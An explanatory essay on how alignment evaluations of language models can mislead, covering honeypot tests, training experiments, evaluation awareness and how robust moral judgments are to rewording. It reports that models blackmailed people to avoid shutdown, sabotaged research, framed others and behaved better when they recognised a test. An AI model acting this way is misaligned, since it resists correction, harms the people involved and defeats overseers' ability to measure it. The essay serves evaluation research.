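A score on SWE-bench Verified predicts how well a model will fix more bugs of the same kind, but an alignment evaluation has to predict what a model will do in situations its developers never thought of. There is often no answer key, because people disagree about what a good response is. When developers catch a model misbehaving in a test, they usually train it to stop, so a consistently good response may be a learned reaction to that kind of test.

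### One scenario under four edits

Suppose an AI agent keeps a bakery's records. Several customers have fallen ill after eating cream cakes, and a health inspector has asked for the refrigerator's temperature log. If the owner tells the agent to delete the log, the agent should refuse.

The table shows how three idealized models would respond. The first has stored a refusal for this scenario. The second has stored a rule against deleting records and applies it without checking whether it fits. The third works out what to do from the facts.

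| Version | Stored refusal | Stored rule | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Reworded: "get rid of the fridge readings" | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Morally irrelevant change: the agent has a different name | Refuses, if it still recognizes the scenario | Refuses | Refuses |
| Change to the right action: the file is a spare copy, and the inspector has the original | Refuses | Refuses | Deletes |
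| Same harm by other means: the owner wants weekly averages to replace the readings | Complies | Complies | Refuses |

As with the two-by-two table for the baker problem, the versions with an unchanged right answer provide little information. The fourth row is more informative, but its right answer is disputable, unlike the number of rolls left in the baker problem. A cautious person might say that the agent should still refuse because it can't check the owner's claim about the inspector.

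*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) uses edits like the one in the fourth row, which change a scenario's moral meaning but keep most of its words. In earlier research, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. A model could reach a correlation that high by responding to familiar wording, in which case these edits should change its ratings less than they change people's.

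Even the agent's name can affect the result of an evaluation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a scenario about cancer research when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to behaving like AIs in fiction.

### Training close to the test and far from it

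That scenario is one of a family of tests that Anthropic began publishing in 2025. In the best-known one, a model works as an email agent at a fictional company. It learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers often tried to blackmail that person. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it offers a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

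Kutasov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. They first generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave. This had surprisingly little effect. They then added instructions that made the model discuss its ethical obligations in its responses, and removed the instructions before training. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior on three honeypot tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

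| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, with ethical reasons | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked quite different from the test. A user faced the dilemma, and the model only had to discuss it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to relax a rule that requires human approval for drastic defensive measures.

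The models in the last two rows scored about the same but behaved differently on a broader automated assessment that the training did not target. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior there, and the model trained on advice did best. An evaluator could not have predicted this from the 1% score alone.

The reasons in the training data and how much the data differs from the test both seem to matter. The 85-million-token dataset contained reasons but apparently taught the model little that carried over. The advice data worked only when the advice was good. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of 1%.

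Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. These models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of both lowered the rate on the blackmail test alone from 65% to 19%. To check whether the models had merely memorized the constitution, they compared the models' factual recall of it with their behavior. Models that recalled it better also behaved better, which they take as evidence that the models had partly internalized it. But the models had trained on different amounts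 of text, and more text could have improved recall and behavior separately.

### A result that did not carry over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found less benefit from such documents. The researchers further trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about AIs that choose to misbehave, and a third skipped this step. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training.

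The documents made a consistent difference only on questions that resembled them. On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples first and the one trained on bad examples last. Those two copies scored about the same on five of seven tests in a chat format. Of the other two tests, the copy trained on good examples did better on one about blackmail, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on one about concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, their average scores were not significantly different.

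With either set of documents, the model also behaved at least as well as the baseline on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment might make the topic more salient to a model, however the AIs in them behave. One of Anthropic's experiments compared a model trained on stories about good AIs with just one other model, which was trained on no stories, so it doesn't rule out that stories about bad AIs would have helped too.

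But Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character and principles, while OpenAI's described AIs in general. OpenAI also left out safety training, which might have strengthened the effect. Its negative result covers only one dataset and one model, and it doesn't contradict the advice experiment, which used no such documents.

### Firm rules and the reasons behind them

Models trained on the same good behavior can later behave differently. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two copies of a small Llama model. One copy was trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Both were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy then preferred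 cheaper art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions, a difference that a test about cheese could not have revealed.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing rules. All versions contained the same five rules, but one added the reasons for each rule and another added more detailed subrules. They trained two Qwen models on each version and placed them in scenarios where they could do harm to avoid being replaced. When trained on the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B misinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Both additions also lowered the overall rate of misbehavior.

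These results support two views of a stable response. One is that, for some conduct, a developer wants a fixed response. An agent that always refuses to delete records under investigation, however the owner's story is edited, is predictable and hard to manipulate, so its stability counts as a success. It will sometimes refuse needlessly, as in the fourth row of the bakery table, but that may be acceptable.

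On the other view, such stability predicts little about cases unlike the examples used to teach the rule. In the fifth row, replacing the readings with weekly averages destroys the evidence without deleting any file. A model that had refused a thousand requests to delete logs might still agree to this. An evaluator testing a firm rule should therefore include cases that cause the same harm without the familiar cues.

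Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model behaved much more consistently than its predecessors across retries of similar conversations. Anthropic took this as some assurance that its tests would predict behavior in real use. But it also warned that a consistent model would be better able to pursue a harmful goal subtly across many separate conversations.

### Evaluation awareness

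A model can also behave well because it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term "evaluation awareness" to a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted awareness, in which a model mentions the test without being asked, from prompted awareness, in which researchers ask it to tell tests from real use.

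An evaluation can underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of some kind but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of them. The evaluator will underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

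Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew wide attention to the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. In about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, it refused or remarked on the setup because it suspected a test or trick. In the AI Security Institute's scenarios, it showed unprompted awareness of being tested 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. When asked directly, however, Sonnet 4.5 was no better than earlier models at recognizing tests. It may have become more likely to mention that it might be in a test without becoming better at detecting one.

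Anthropic ran about 52,000 honeypot prompts on Sonnet 4.5 and found only two deceptive actions. It later withheld its full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5, explaining that the prompts were many similar variants of three core scenarios and that the model had probably recognized them throughout. Like paraphrases of one math problem, such variants are hardly independent tests, so the Sonnet 4.5 result is less reassuring than it sounds.

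To estimate how much awareness affected Sonnet 4.5's behavior, the researchers suppressed internal activity associated with tests and fiction, the same kind of intervention that Hong and colleagues used on their reasoning direction. The researchers tried 14 directions in the model's activity, and the table gives the highest resulting rates of misbehavior.

| Test | Mentioned a test | Misbehavior, normal | Misbehavior, awareness suppressed | Misbehavior, Sonnet 4 |
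|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots much like its training scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the first test, suppressing ten random features of the model's activity caused no misbehavior, so the effect probably didn't come from disruption alone. Awareness therefore seems to explain part of Sonnet 4.5's good behavior, but it can't easily explain the whole improvement on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 was far worse. The largest effect came on the test that most resembled the training data, where a learned reaction would be most likely. But choosing the highest of 14 results exaggerates the effect, and Anthropic can't rule out that some of the directions also encoded ethical behavior.

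For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed all honeypot-like prompts from training. The model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because Anthropic had also trained it to think about why users ask their questions. Suppressing its awareness of being tested increased misbehavior only slightly and in a few settings, although the method differed somewhat from the earlier one. Anthropic no longer treats the honeypots as its main evidence about this kind of risk.

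*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, an outside commentary, welcomes the change and argues that developers shouldn't train on synthetic honeypots that they also use as tests. It suggests training a model to behave the same way in openly hypothetical scenarios as in real ones, so that recognizing a test wouldn't change its behavior. A commenter objects that this could teach the model to keep what it has noticed out of its written reasoning. Rewarding only the final action might avoid that pressure, but another reply expresses doubt that the lesson would carry over to cases where the model is less sure whether it is being tested.

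Removing the honeypots did not end evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, though this had only modest effects on its behavior. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5, released the same month, did not always put its awareness into words, so evaluators can't eliminate the problem just by discarding transcripts that mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator had already declined to give a verdict on one leading model because it so often mentioned being tested.

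Events outside the planned measurements can also change a risk assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Do moral judgments survive rewording?

Many alignment evaluations consist of asking a model for its judgment, and the answer can depend on how the question is asked. For this reason, Scherrer and colleagues averaged over several question formats and answer orders in a 2023 survey. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models' judgments changed across paraphrases.

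The most detailed recent evidence comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). The researchers took 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither. They then changed either the story or the way they asked for a verdict.

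| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
| Different point of view, such as third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, placed in the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice instead of a fixed set of verdicts | 55.0% |

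Even irrelevant surface edits seem to have had a small effect on models' verdicts in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. They attribute most of the changed verdicts, or flips, after these edits to noise, because models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of the unedited dilemmas. But that figure counts every dilemma on which any of three runs differed, whereas a flip compares one new run with the most common verdict of three. If a model's verdict varies between two options, chance alone would produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of its self-disagreement rate. For GPT-4.1, that would be 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% observed.

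The figure in the last row is probably too high. Another model sorted the free-form advice into verdicts, and when two people sorted a sample, they agreed only 66% of the time. Still, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, which is hard to explain by random sorting errors. People usually ask for advice in their own words, so a multiple-choice test may poorly reflect the advice they will get.

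Output entropy predicted how likely a verdict was to change when the story was edited. When entropy was low, meaning the model nearly always gave the same verdict to the unedited story, the estimated chance of a flip was 15–25%. When the verdicts were more spread out, it was 35–55%. The study had no answer key, so its results don't show whether the stable verdicts were right.

Newer models may change their answers less when a question is paraphrased. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each kept its verdict on at least nine of ten reworded scenarios. But with only ten scenarios, a model that generally kept 80% of its verdicts would still keep all ten about 11% of the time. Some verdicts also changed with the demographic details of the people involved. GPT-5.5's verdicts did so on two of ten scenarios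 when it answered immediately and on one when it reasoned first.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that the order and wording of scenarios affect people's moral judgments too, and that nobody has settled whether the effects are larger in models. Some changes *should* affect a judgment. For example, a reader may reasonably assign blame differently if the narrator adds that the other person has done the same thing before.

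### Consistency as a measure of quality

When a question has no answer key, an evaluator might check whether a model's answers are consistent instead. People who disagree about whether insects are conscious can still agree that a model should give the same answer to two equivalent questions on the subject. A computer can check this, so developers could also reward models for consistency.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that this can fail. They trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. The researchers hoped better arguments would lead to better judgments.

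| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became twice as consistent, but its judgment improved on no other measure, apart from a negligible change in how often it sided with the narrator. Showing the original model four worked examples, without training, reduced the flips further, to 2.1%, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt. They trained one small model, with a single run for each setup, so other models may respond differently.

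Oesterheld tested the idea on a task with known scores, in which models rate critiques of arguments on philosophical and other conceptual questions. He made 398 slightly reworded critiques and measured

inconsistency = average of (rating of original − rating of rewording)² / variance of all the model's ratings

The inconsistency for a pair is the squared difference between a model's ratings of a critique and its rewording, divided by the variance of the model's ratings. Each rating is an average over many samples. Dividing by the variance prevents a model from looking consistent just by giving everything nearly the same rating. If a model rates a critique 0.6 and its rewording 0.7, and its ratings have a variance of 0.04, the inconsistency for that pair is 0.1² / 0.04 = 0.25.

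Across 32 models, the more consistent ones tended to rank critiques more accurately, with a correlation of 0.38. This figure excludes one extremely inconsistent model, and including it would lower the correlation to 0.19. More capable models may simply be better at both, so Oesterheld also varied the instructions and temperature for a single model, GPT-5 Nano, and found a correlation of 0.24. In a similar test with the older Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was only 0.03. At a correlation of 0.24, consistency accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little for choosing between two sets of instructions.

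Inconsistency is more useful evidence than consistency. If a model puts the probability that insects are conscious at 70% under one wording and 30% under an equivalent one, at least one answer is mistaken, whether or not insects are conscious.
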